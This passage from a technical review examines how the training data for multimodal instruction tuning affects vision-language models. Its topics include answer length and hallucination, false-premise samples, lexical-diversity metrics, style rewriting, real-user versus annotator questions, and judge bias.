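Many of the constraints in *MM-IFEval* have little to do with vision, a weakness it shares with the OmniAlign-V samples, whose added instructions are designed not to depend on the image. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a model satisfies an MM-IFEval constraint without receiving the image, and proposes tasks tied to visible content, such as comparing the clothing of two people. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) broadens the range to 52 types of constraint, including attempts to hijack the model with conflicting instructions, and provides data for reinforcement learning. In *MMIFEvol*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues criticise earlier datasets for not sorting instructions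 by difficulty.

None of this establishes that a wider spread of formats is valuable in itself. Zhao and colleagues, Shiono and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues all changed the formats in their data, but none of them reports a comparison that varies the formats while holding the average length fixed. FOVIT would make such a test easy. Researchers could train a model on its answers after deleting the format instructions from the questions. This would keep the average length and the spread of formats but remove the reason for each format, so the difference from ordinary FOVIT would measure the value of fitting the format to the question. To measure the value of spread, they could compare the version without instructions with a set of answers in a uniform format and of the same average length.

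### How longer answers can add errors

A longer answer gives a model more opportunities to be wrong. If an answer makes $n$ separate claims about the image and each is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false claim is

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If 5% of a model's claims are wrong, an answer with two claims contains an error about 10% of the time, and an answer with twelve claims about 46% of the time. A study that counts answers with errors will therefore find more hallucination in longer answers, even if the training data had no effect on the model's error rate per claim.

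Training on long answers could also raise the error rate per claim. GPT-4 could not see the pictures and worked from captions and object positions, so the more it wrote, the further it had to go beyond that information. A model trained on its answers may learn to do the same.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* that synthetic answers are generally long and describe objects, activities or relationships that are not in the image. For their own dataset, LRV-Instruction, they had GPT-4 keep its answers under 30 words and removed any that were longer. They also gave the model richer descriptions, with captions for about 21 regions of each image.

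Liu and colleagues' evidence on length is indirect. In their tests, GPT-4 graded accuracy from 0 to 10, giving LLaVA 4.36 and InstructBLIP 5.93. Liu and colleagues suggest that LLaVA did worse "probably" because its training answers were longer and contained irrelevant information. But the two models also differ in architecture and in nearly every property of their training data. Measuring the effect of length would require training one model on long and short versions of the same answers, which the study did not do.

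Other results are mixed on whether longer answers in the training data increase hallucination. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, training on Vision-Flan, which has mostly short answers, gave slightly better results on hallucination tests than training on the LLaVA-1.5 mixture. Ding and colleagues designed many of their tasks to produce long answers, yet instruction tuning on them raised scores on POPE, the absent-object test, by 1.6 points for LLaVA-NeXT and 2.9 for Qwen2-VL-7B. However, a model could improve on POPE's yes/no questions and still invent details when writing a paragraph.

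Zhao and colleagues did not test OmniAlign-V on any benchmark designed to measure hallucination. Their models' MM-Vet scores rose, which is mildly reassuring because that test grades correctness, but the scores do not measure how many false details the longer answers contain.

### Questions with false premises

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists several ways to reduce hallucination through training data. Developers can add counterfactual examples or reasoning data, remove errors from existing datasets, or include negative samples, such as those in LRV-Instruction. A negative sample pairs a question or instruction that misdescribes the image with an answer that corrects the mistake.

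LRV-Instruction contains 400,000 positive and negative samples. The negative samples have three kinds of false premise. Some mention things absent from the picture, such as a hot air balloon. Others give a real object the wrong attributes, such as the wrong colours for a woman's clothes. The third kind changes facts, such as a name, date or number, in the captions of news photographs and charts.

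Liu and colleagues wanted to correct a strong bias towards "yes". On POPE, LLaVA-13B had an accuracy of 50% and an $F_1$ of 0.66 on all three versions of the test. A model that answers "yes" to everything would get almost exactly these scores. Half of its answers would be correct, and with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

They then retrained mPLUG-Owl, another vision-language model, with LRV-Instruction in place of the LLaVA data in its original mixture.

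| Absent objects in the POPE questions | Original mPLUG-Owl-7B | With LRV-Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 52% | 86% |
| Common in the image collection | 57% | 73% |
| Often found with objects in the image | 60% | 65% |

Negative samples taught the model to say no, but it still struggled, and gained less, when the context made the absent object more plausible. On MME, the retrained model's accuracy also rose more on questions whose answer is no (from 55% to 78%) than on those whose answer is yes (from 62% to 69%).

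Another experiment shows that the proportion of negative samples can determine the model's default answer. Trained only on positive samples, the model answered essentially all the positive questions correctly but fewer than 10% of the negative ones. Trained only on negative samples, it answered 10% of the positive questions correctly and more than 90% of the negative ones. Equal numbers of each were a good compromise, with correct answers to 92% of the positive questions and more than 80% of the negative ones. A mixture with twice as many positive as negative samples did better on the positive questions (95%), although Liu and colleagues write that the balanced mixture was best on both sets.

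The swap in mPLUG-Owl's data changed more than the number of false premises. LRV-Instruction is larger than the LLaVA data and has shorter answers, more kinds of tasks and more detailed source descriptions. Any of these differences could have contributed, although the negative samples most easily explain the large improvement on "no" questions.

People also liked the shorter, more accurate answers. Three specialists in language processing graded six models on a held-out part of LRV-Instruction, and all three ranked the retrained mPLUG-Owl first. One of them gave it an average of 3.58 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.90 for the original model. This is a counterexample to the idea that people always prefer longer answers, but the test contains many questions with false premises, where agreeing at length is a serious fault. Its questions also came from the same pipeline as the training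 data.

Estimates of LRV-Instruction's quality differ. Ten annotators checked 500 samples for Liu and colleagues and found 85% of the answers acceptable, while Du and colleagues judged 65% of 100 samples correct. The difference is about four standard errors, so the two groups probably applied different standards. For example, an answer with a small mistake may count as acceptable but not as correct.

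The two groups also obtained incompatible results from training MiniGPT-4 on the dataset. In the perception half of MME, Du and colleagues' version answered both questions correctly for only 3.1% of the pictures, so it answered at most 51.6% of the individual questions correctly. The standard MME score adds these two percentages for each of ten subjects, which limits this version to about 550 out of 2,000. Liu and colleagues report 896, up from 616 before training. The groups must have trained the model or read its answers differently, and the benefit of negative samples may depend on those differences.

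### Combining several models' readings of a chart

Errors in training answers are easier to detect when the answers describe charts, because many of the claims are numbers or trends that can be checked. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o explained the background of a chart well but often misread its text and numbers. The best open models read charts more accurately but explained them less fully, so the researchers combined answers from GPT-4o and the open models.

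GPT-4o, InternVL2-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B answer each question separately. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, then extracts the objective facts from each answer and compares them. If the facts conflict enough to support different conclusions, the pipeline discards the sample or flags it for review. If they differ only slightly, it inserts the detailed facts from Qwen2-VL-72B's answer into GPT-4o's explanation. Finally, two authors check the merged answers and remove incorrect ones.

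The size of a conflict matters because correcting a number can make an explanation worse. If GPT-4o reads 42% where the chart has 47%, its explanation of why the share is rising probably still holds after the number is corrected. But if it mistakes a fall for a rise, correcting the numbers would leave a detailed explanation of something that did not happen.

Agreement between models is good evidence of accuracy only if they make different mistakes. If two models each misread one value in ten, and their errors are independent, both will misread the same value only one time in a hundred, and they will rarely give the same wrong answer. But small print or overlapping lines are likely to cause errors in several models at once. Filtering by agreement also tends to remove the charts that are hardest for models to read, from which a model in training might learn the most.

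Zhao and colleagues added the 11,000 chart samples to the training data together with the other infographics. They did not train a model on the unmerged answers from GPT-4o for comparison, so the effect of merging on accuracy or preference is unknown.

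## Vocabulary and sentence style

One answer in LLaVA-Instruct is "The wine glass is half full." In *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions*, Jing, Fei and Lu had the language model Vicuna rewrite this answer in Vicuna's own style, as "The wine glass is partially filled." Both sentences have six words and state the same fact, so any difference in their effect on a model must come from the wording.

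Some developers word the same request in many ways in the training data so that the model does not depend on one phrasing. Jing and colleagues instead made the training answers resemble what the language model would have written on its own, and report better results on open-ended requests.

### Measures of linguistic variety

The simplest measure, distinct-$n$, is the share of a text's $n$-word sequences that are different from one another:

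$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-word sequences}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-word sequences}}$$

Take three questions made from a template and three written freely.

| Templated | Free |
|---|---|
| What colour is the car? | What colour is the car? |
| What colour is the dog? | Which breed is this dog? |
| What colour is the hat? | Does her hat look old? |

Each five-word question contains four two-word sequences, so each set has 12. The templated set has six different ones ("what colour", "colour is", "is the", "the car", "the dog" and "the hat"), so its distinct-2 is 0.5. In the free set all 12 are different, so its distinct-2 is 1.

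The distinct-$n$ score depends on the amount of text. A thousand questions from this template, each about a different object, would score only 0.25. Freely written text also scores lower as it gets longer, because common word pairs recur. Distinct-$n$ is therefore useful only for comparing samples of the same size.

MTLD, the "measure of textual lexical diversity", reduces this problem. It tracks the type-token ratio (distinct-1) word by word from the start of a text. The ratio begins at 1 and falls as words recur. When it reaches 0.72, the segment ends and a new one starts with the next word. MTLD is the average segment length, so a score of 60 means that the text typically runs for about 60 words before its vocabulary becomes that repetitive.

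In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated MTLD scores for 15 text-only instruction datasets, which ranged from 53.0 to 86.6. They also list length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates for versions of Llama 3 8B trained on nine of these datasets. The rank correlation between MTLD and win rate is only about 0.15. UltraChat has a fairly high MTLD of 73.9 and the lowest win rate (8.3%), while MAmmoTH2 has the lowest MTLD and the second-highest win rate (18.5%). The datasets also differ in size, subject and answer quality, any of which could hide a benefit of richer vocabulary, but this comparison gives no reason to choose a dataset by its MTLD.

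Other measures use embeddings, the vectors that represent a text's meaning. The spread of a dataset is the average distance between its vectors. The Vendi score converts the similarities into an effective number of different items:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, where $K$ is the table of similarities between all pairs of the $n$ items. Three identical questions score 1, and three with nothing in common score 3. Three templated questions with a similarity of 0.8 between each pair would score 1.6, while three free questions with a similarity of 0.2 would score 2.9.

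Embedding measures are better at detecting a narrow range of topics than a narrow style. "Half full" and "partially filled" have nearly the same meaning, so their vectors should be close together. A dataset with a high Vendi score could still have the same sentence structure throughout.

### Varying the wording of questions

Early datasets got their variety from templates. *InstructBLIP* (2023) used 10 to 15 handwritten templates for every task. *Investigating the Scaling Effect of Instruction Templates for Training Multimodal Language Model* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested how many templates are useful. It used 24 handwritten sentence patterns with gaps, each filled from a list of interchangeable words or phrases. A pattern with three gaps and five options for each yields $5^3 = 125$ templates, and the 24 patterns together yield about 15,000.

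The researchers applied 10, 100, 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 of these templates to the LLaVA-1.5 mixture, keeping the number of training samples the same, and trained a 7-billion- and a 13-billion-parameter model on each version. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks, phrased with 100 templates from the generator and 25 that they had written separately.

Most models trained with varied templates did better than those trained on the original data. Average accuracy peaked at 5,000 templates for the smaller model and at 100 for the larger one, then declined. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models need fewer templates.

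The location of the peaks is uncertain. The tests used only 100 questions from each benchmark, and the 100 phrasings of each question are not independent samples. With 500 questions in total, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Each point on the curve also comes from only one training run.

The experiment also covers a narrow kind of variety. The test templates vary the wording around a question and its answer options but leave the question itself unchanged. They don't cover a user asking "Is this safe to eat?" instead of "What species is this mushroom?", which is a different question. The experiment measured accuracy, so the results do not show whether people would prefer the models' answers.

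### Repetition in generated instructions

A generator that writes each instruction from scratch can still produce repetitive text. In *Instruction Distillation*, Jindal, Pal and Chowdhury (2026) measured how much the image helps to prevent this repetition. They had a vision-language model write rules for identifying the pet breed or aircraft type in each training image. Then they gave it the same prompt with only the name of the breed or type and no image.

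| Measure | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Share identical to another instruction for the same class | 65.3% | 1.7% |
| Share of three-word sequences that occur only once | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Type-token ratio | 0.0029 | 0.0038 |

When the generator did not receive the image, about two thirds of the instructions were exact copies of another. Much of this repetition is unsurprising, because all requests about the same breed were then identical. The result mainly shows that a generator needs varied input to produce varied text. GPT-4 received a different description of each image for LLaVA-Instruct, so there is no reason to expect as much repetition there.

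Jindal and colleagues placed the rules in a model's prompt to help it classify new pictures, rather than using them as instruction-tuning data. The repetition did limited harm in this use. The rules written with the image raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.7 points for pets and 1.3 to 1.8 points for aircraft. For pets, the advantage was largest when the prompt contained 25 rules, as expected if repeated rules add little to each other.

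Text-only training data offers a closer parallel. Zhu and colleagues generated instructions from web documents by imagining, for each document, a user with a reason to ask something. A model trained on 100,000 of these instructions scored 15.6 on AlpacaEval 2. When the generator had only example instructions, the score was 10.6 or 10.9, depending on how they chose the examples. Greater variety could explain the gap, but so could harder or more realistic questions.

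### Rewriting answers in the model's own style

Jing and colleagues define "writing manner" as the vocabulary, grammar and sentence structure chosen to express a given meaning. One of their examples is a training answer in which an image "showcases" a kite-flying event, where Vicuna would have written "depicts".

Training on the less familiar word changes the model more. If $p$ is the probability of the word in the training answer and $z$ is the score from which the model computes that probability, then

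$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Suppose Vicuna gives "depicts" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "showcases" 0.05. Training on either word raises its score with a strength of one minus its probability, which is 0.4 for "depicts" and 0.95 for "showcases". The larger update teaches the model nothing more about the image. Jing and colleagues argue that many such updates move the language model away from the distribution it learned earlier and damage its abilities, which makes its answers about images worse.

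To reduce these pushes, they had each base language model rewrite the answers in the 158,000 conversation samples of the LLaVA-1.5 mixture. The model received the question and the original answer, but no image, and had to revise the answer in its own style without changing the meaning. They left the questions unchanged, along with the text-only chats and the academic samples, whose short answers leave little room for rewording.

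The same model then reviewed each revision. It had to reject any that changed the meaning, added or omitted information, or did not match the model's own style. When it rejected a revision, the original answer stayed in the dataset. Vicuna-7B rejected about 2,000 revisions (0.55%). One of these had changed female skiers to male skiers, another had changed green street signs to red ones, and a third had changed a plaid shirt to a striped one.

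Small changes in meaning could still pass the review. One original answer describes a chair as part of a furniture set "likely for dining or working". The revised version has "designed for dining or working", which turns a guess into a statement. Jing and colleagues present this as a successful rewording.

Four people compared 100 revised answers with samples of the original dataset's style and the language model's style. They judged 90.5% of Vicuna-7B's revisions and 94.5% of Qwen-7B's to be closer to the language model's style. Jing and colleagues then trained each vision-language model on the original mixture and on the rewritten one, with the samples in the same order.

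| Model | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 63.4 → 67.5 | 30.5 → 31.9 | 64.3 → 66.6 |
| LLaVA-13B | 70.7 → 72.9 | 35.4 → 36.6 | 67.7 → 67.3 |
| QwenVL | 70.5 → 72.3 | 41.7 → 44.3 | 71.8 → 72.0 |
| LLaVA-7B, language model frozen | 58.8 → 59.4 | 28.9 → 29.8 | 45.5 → 46.8 |

All eight scores on the two open-ended tests rose, which would be unlikely if rewriting had no effect. The size of the effect is much less certain. The repeated runs of the first LLaVA on 60 open questions imply that the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and LLaVA-7B's gain of 4.1 points is only about one and a half times that.

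Leaving out the review stage changed about one in 180 of the rewritten answers, yet the LLaVA-Bench score rose from 67.5 to 68.6, which is another indication of the noise. Two rewordings of the rewriting prompt gave 69.8 and 67.4. These scores all exceed the baseline of 63.4, but that baseline is a single run. Wu and colleagues report 68.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on the full original mixture, although a different version of the judge could explain the higher score.

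### How far familiarity explains the gain

Rewriting might help simply because it tidies up the answers. To test this, Jing and colleagues trained LLaVA-7B on answers that Qwen-7B had rewritten in its own style. They also had Vicuna revise the answers, either with no instruction about style or in "plain English" as if for children.

They measured familiarity with perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 3.4 means that the model assigns the correct next token a geometric-average probability of about $1/3.4$, or 29%. To measure it, they froze the language model, trained the rest of the network, and then calculated the perplexity of answers from 3,000 held-out samples.

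| Answers used to train LLaVA-7B | Perplexity | LLaVA-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.413 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| Rewritten by Vicuna in its own style | 3.298 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| Revised by Vicuna, no style specified | 3.395 | 66.2 | 66.4 |
| Rewritten by Vicuna in "plain English" | 3.465 | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| Rewritten by Qwen-7B in its own style | not reported | 63.8 | 64.4 |

The Qwen-7B row is the best evidence for familiarity. Qwen-7B's answers went through the same procedure but brought almost no improvement to LLaVA-7B. Qwen-7B might just be a worse editor, but QwenVL scored higher with Qwen-7B's answers than with Vicuna's, by 72.3 to 71.0 on LLaVA-Bench and 72.0 to 71.3 on MMBench. A difference in editing skill cannot explain why each model did better with its own language model's text. However, QwenVL's gaps are small, so the evidence comes mostly from LLaVA-7B.

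The perplexities fit less well, because revision without a specified style achieved only about a sixth of the drop in perplexity but about two thirds of the gain on LLaVA-Bench and nine tenths of the gain on MMBench. Jing and colleagues say this kind of revision improves results far less than their own method does, but that is not true of these two tests. Text from a model's own language model may help in a way that perplexity does not measure, or Vicuna's revisions may have improved the answers in other respects. The paper does not report whether the answers became shorter or better organised.

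If unfamiliar wording damages the language model, rewriting should also improve answers to text-only requests. On AlpacaEval, LLaVA-7B's win rate rose only from 5.19% to 5.28%, and QwenVL's from 2.99% to 3.16%. Both gains are smaller than the standard error, which is between 0.6 and 0.8 points for such rates with 805 questions.

The results for the model with a frozen language model give the proposed mechanism some support, since training cannot damage that language model and the gain on LLaVA-Bench was only 0.6 points. But the same model also gained 1.3 points on MMBench, more than half the gain of the model with a trainable one. Jing and colleagues suggest that the rewritten answers are easier to fit even when the language model does not change.

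### Varied questions and familiar answers

The case for variety mostly concerns the questions in a training sample, while the case for familiarity mostly concerns the answers. Because the loss covers only the answer, an unusual question changes the request the model learns to respond to but does not train it to write in an unusual way. A developer could therefore vary the questions, as Wang and colleagues did, and keep the answers in the base model's style, as Jing and colleagues did.

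This combination is plausible, but neither paper tested it. A direct test would train four models, one for each pairing of original or varied questions with original or rewritten answers, and have people compare the results. Jing and colleagues also did not measure how varied the rewritten answers were. Vicuna sampled each word from its five most probable candidates, which favours common wording and could have narrowed the vocabulary.

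A language model can write a recipe, a joke and a formal letter in different styles, all familiar to it, so familiar answers need not be uniform. Training on one standard explanatory style could make the other styles less likely, even if the explanatory style is the model's own. The LLaVA-Instruct conversations contain few requests that would reveal this effect.

A dataset whose style is familiar to Vicuna may not suit Qwen, so a developer would have to repeat the rewriting and review for every new language model. For LLaVA-7B, each step took about as long as the instruction tuning itself, roughly 10 hours on eight A800 GPUs. The method also depends on the rewriter's skill. Vicuna-13B tended to add redundant words, which Jing and colleagues give as a reason for LLaVA-13B's smaller gains.

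### Shared habits of teacher models

Many developers take their answers from a stronger teacher model instead. Evidence from text-only models suggests that using several teachers may widen the range of styles only slightly. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 language models. For the 25 models in their main analysis, the average similarity between a model's own answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

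Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth. When all 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

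Random pairs of answers in the study had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a fair baseline, because most of the pairs answered different requests. Fifty people describing the same phone case would also write similar descriptions. The repeated phrases are stronger evidence of shared wording than the average similarity scores.

A vision-language model trained on such answers could pick up the same phrases, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this. They list shared data and contamination with model-written text among the possible causes of the similarity. Jing and colleagues found that the GPT-4-written answers in LLaVA-Instruct were more predictable to Vicuna, which had trained on ChatGPT conversations, than to Qwen-7B (perplexity 3.4 versus 4.2). This is consistent with Vicuna having picked up phrasing from its training data, although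 the two models differ in many other ways.

Judge models are poorly suited to measuring how much wording matters. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared the averages with scores from judge models and reward models. The scores matched human ratings less closely among answers that people considered about equally good. People will often rate two answers about equally when only the wording differs, so a difference of a few points on LLaVA-Bench may not reflect any human preference.

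## Who wrote the questions and answers

A training question about a picture can come from a user who wants to know something, an annotator paid to write one, or a teacher model. Language models write most of the long answers, even in datasets known for their human annotation, so the datasets differ mainly in who asks the questions and who checks the answers.

### Questions from real users

VisionArena-Chat contains 200,000 conversations in 138 languages between about 73,000 users and 45 models. Chou and colleagues collected them on Chatbot Arena between February and September 2024. They grouped 50,000 of the English conversations by topic. Users often asked for help with maths or programming problems, the name of a painting or place, an analysis of a table or diagram, an explanation of a joke, or a story based on a picture. Most of the questions require reading text in the image.

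In most of these conversations, users chose the model themselves. They asked about homework, code and diagrams more often than users who voted in anonymous battles, where captioning, humour and creative writing were more common. Chou and colleagues suspect that people who pick a model want to use a commercial product for free to help with their daily tasks. If so, VisionArena-Chat is closer to everyday use than the battles that determine a model's rating.

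About 15% of the conversations are less natural because they concern an image from the site's "random image" button, which draws on existing collections such as New Yorker cartoons and scanned documents. Before releasing the data, Chou and colleagues used an automatic detector to remove content with human faces, so models trained on it get little practice with photographs of people.

Models wrote all the answers, which average 634 tokens, and no annotator corrected them. Some are probably wrong, given how often voters rejected both answers in homework battles.

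### Training on users' conversations

Chou and colleagues selected 100,000 conversations with the best models and tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on them. For comparison, they tuned the same model on 100,000 samples from LLaVA-Instruct-158K. Both runs made three passes over the data with the image encoder frozen. The last column of the table shows Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model.

| Test | LLaVA-Instruct, 100,000 samples | VisionArena-Chat, 100,000 samples | Meta's version, over 3 million samples |
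|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | 1067.6 | 1437.0 | 1421.7 |
| MME, cognition | 262.1 | 345.4 | 327.5 |
| HallusionBench | 38.7 | 45.2 | 48.6 |
| MMMU | 27.9 | 43.0 | 50.7 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12 | 27 | 28 |
| WildVision-Bench | 10.4 | 56.9 | 47.2 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 17 points on MMMU and 46 on WildVision-Bench. The WildVision-Bench figure matches the table, but the table's MMMU gain is only 15.1 points.

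Real questions alone may not account for these gains, because the answers also came from different models. LLaVA-Instruct's answers came from a text-only GPT-4, whereas those in the VisionArena sample came from 16 much newer models that received the images, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four versions of GPT-4o. The images also differ, since LLaVA-Instruct uses only everyday photographs. Training on GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions about everyday photographs might have produced much of the same improvement.

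Some of the MMMU gain may also come from training on multiple-choice questions. A score of 27.9 is barely better than guessing among four options. LLaVA-Instruct has no multiple-choice questions, but users' homework often includes them.

Overlap with the test questions is a less likely explanation. Chou and colleagues searched VisionArena-Chat for near-copies of benchmark questions and found 47 matches for MMMU (0.4% of the benchmark), 23 for MMMU-Pro (1.3%) and none for MME or HallusionBench. They list no result for WildVision-Bench, where the gain was largest.

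Two further experiments could separate the effect of the questions from that of the answers. In one, a single model would answer both the users' questions and LLaVA-Instruct's, so that only the questions and their images differed. In the other, researchers could use votes from the site's anonymous battles to train one model on the winning answers and another on the losing ones, with the same questions and images.

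### Questions from paid annotators

In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) built PixMo, a collection of datasets made without answers from any other vision-language model, and trained the Molmo models on it. For the captions, they asked annotators to describe each image aloud for 60 to 90 seconds. People who type tend to mention only a few obvious things, and they can paste in text from a chatbot. Speaking is faster and produces more detail, and the recording shows that the description came from a person. The annotators had a list of seven questions to cover, such as what objects are present, what the text says and what is in the background.

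Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a text-only language model turned the transcripts into tidy captions. The captions for the 712,000 images average 196 words, compared with 11 in the COCO collection.

For another part, PixMo-AskModelAnything, annotators chose an image and wrote a question about it. A text-only language model wrote the answer from a machine-written caption and text extracted from the image by optical character recognition. The annotator checked the answer, explaining what was wrong and requesting revisions until they could accept it. This produced 162,000 question-answer pairs about 73,000 images.

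Deitke and colleagues compared 27 models using 325,000 ratings from about 870 people. Molmo-72B came second with an Elo rating of 1077, just behind GPT-4o's 1079. Qwen2-VL-72B scored nearly as well as Molmo on benchmarks (an average of 79.4 against 81.2), but its Elo rating was only 1037.

Molmo-72B did less well on Chatbot Arena, which is independent of its developers. It trailed the same version of GPT-4o by 98 points, a gap at which GPT-4o would be expected to win 64% of their contests, and led Qwen2-VL-72B by 2 points instead of 40. Deitke and colleagues attribute the different ranking to the many counting and description questions in their data, at which Molmo is especially good. They also recruited the people who wrote the test questions from the workers who had annotated their other data. Using the same workers can make training and test questions alike, just as using GPT-4o to write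 both can.

### How people rated each part of PixMo

In a smaller evaluation, people compared the standard 7-billion-parameter Molmo with versions trained on different data. Each pair of models answered the same 500 questions. The win rates in the table exclude ties.

| Training data | Win rate against standard Molmo | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PixMo and academic data | | 76.9 |
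| GPT-4o captions in place of the human ones | 55% | 77.5 |
| No questions written by a language model from captions | 50% | 77.0 |
| No academic data | 42% | not reported |
| No annotators' questions (AskModelAnything) | 40% | 76.8 |
| No spoken captions | 35% | 74.9 |
| Academic data only | 17% | 72.5 |

Ties made up 50% to 60% of the votes in the two comparisons that Deitke and colleagues describe in detail. If that was typical and each question received one vote, each win rate is based on about 200 to 250 non-tied votes and has a standard error of a little over 3 percentage points.

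The version trained only on academic questions lost 83% of the human-judged comparisons that had a winner. This confirms what judge models had indicated, that training only on short factual questions leads to unpopular answers.

The rows on written questions are the best evidence that it matters who writes the questions. Removing the annotators' questions reduced the win rate to 40%, about three standard errors below an even split, although they accounted for only 3.8% of the fine-tuning samples. Removing the language model's questions, which accounted for 5.7%, made no difference. The benchmark average barely changed in either case, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that neither set was needed.

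In both sets, a text-only language model wrote the answers from descriptions of the image, so better vision in one teacher model cannot explain the contrast. However, annotators also checked the answers to their own questions, and the benefit may come from that checking. The same workforce also wrote the test questions, which may have favoured the annotators' set.

Human captions showed no comparable advantage. A model trained on GPT-4o's captions of the same images won 55% of decided contests against the standard model, which is within sampling error of an even split, and scored slightly higher on benchmarks. Deitke and colleagues conclude that the two sources work about equally well. They defend human captions mainly by arguing that researchers need to know how to build good models without copying proprietary ones.

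The choice of images seems to matter more than who describes them. GPT-4 models wrote the captions in the ShareGPT4V and ShareGPT4o sets, which cover 158,000 images outside PixMo. These captions led to a benchmark average of 74.9, compared with 76.3 for 178,000 PixMo images with human captions. Deitke and colleagues suggest that PixMo's images are more varied and that GPT-4o captions images better than its predecessors did.

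*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Molmo, extends the method to video and sets of images. Annotators again described clips aloud, and a language model merged their words with details from Molmo's captions of single frames. The resulting captions average 924 words per video. Annotators also wrote 140,000 questions about videos. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted each answer from a caption, and the annotator accepted it or improved it in a dialogue with the model.

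Clark and colleagues describe their data as free of distillation from proprietary models. No proprietary model receives the video in this process, but Claude's phrasing can still enter the training answers. In their human evaluation, Molmo2 did at least as well as existing open-weight models and ranked ahead of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Imitating Claude's style would not be enough to put Molmo2 ahead of Claude, so its lead probably reflects other strengths, such as extensive training on video.

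### Filtering a dataset by human rankings

People can also influence a dataset without writing any of it. For *Align2LLaVA*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 and GPT-4V to write several alternative questions and answers for each image. Seven computer science students ranked the alternatives for up to 960 images, and the researchers then trained two reward models to predict the rankings. The students preferred questions that were correct, clear and impossible to answer without the image, and marked down those that revealed what it showed. They judged answers partly on accuracy and relevance.

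The reward model for questions gives a score $f(I, Q)$ to each question $Q$ about an image $I$. Training uses pairs in which the students ranked $Q_i$ above $Q_j$, with a loss that, like DPO's, follows from the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(f(I, Q_i) - f(I, Q_j)\right)\right]$$

The reward model for answers works in the same way but also takes the question as input.

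Huang and colleagues then built a new dataset by having CogVLM-17B, an open vision-language model, write one question and three candidate answers for each of 158,000 photographs. They kept the 30% of samples with the best questions, chose the best answer to each, and kept the best 30% of what remained. This left 9% of the data, or about 14,000 samples. Image descriptions skipped the question stage because their questions came from a fixed list. Finally, Vicuna rewrote the samples in its own style and reviewed the changes, much as in Jing and colleagues' method.

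Huang and colleagues combined the result with captions and short academic questions and trained LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture. Using the selected 14,000 samples instead of all 158,000 raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 43.2 to 50.2 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.6 to 53.0 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Most other changes were small, and accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people, fell by 1.5 and 2.4 points.

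Their ablations of the smaller model show how much of this came from human preferences.

| Synthetic data | LLaVA-Bench | MME, perception |
|---|---|---|
| All 158,000 samples | 43.2 | 1396.9 |
| Random 14,000 | 41.6 | 1405.3 |
| 14,000 selected by the reward models | 42.9 | 1431.3 |
| The same, rewritten by Vicuna | 49.0 | 1408.8 |
| The same, rewritten and reviewed | 50.2 | 1448.0 |

On LLaVA-Bench, selecting data with the reward models gained 1.3 points over selecting it at random, which is well within the noise of a 60-question test. Rewriting and review added another 7.3. Huang and colleagues credit the whole rise from 41.6 to 50.2 to alignment with human preferences, because they compare the random sample with the finished dataset. On MME, selection accounts for 26 of the 43 points gained, so it may have improved accuracy more than the appeal of the answers.

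In a separate test, seven people preferred the final model's answers to the baseline's on 100 images. This supports the method as a whole, but the comparison again includes the effect of the rewriting. A fairer test of the filter would have people compare models trained on the random and selected samples before any rewriting.

The baseline may be low because CogVLM is a weaker teacher than GPT-4. Jing and colleagues measured 63.4 on LLaVA-Bench for the same architecture with the original GPT-4-written conversations, 20 points more than Huang and colleagues got with CogVLM's text. Huang and colleagues ran CogVLM at reduced numerical precision, which may have hurt its answers. The two groups also used different training mixtures, and possibly different versions of the GPT-4 judge, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of the teacher's effect.

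### When the teacher is also the judge

Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o to write much of OmniAlign-V, draft the questions in MM-AlignBench and judge the answers. A student model that learned GPT-4o's style could win more comparisons even if people saw no improvement, because the judge is biased toward text that resembles its own.

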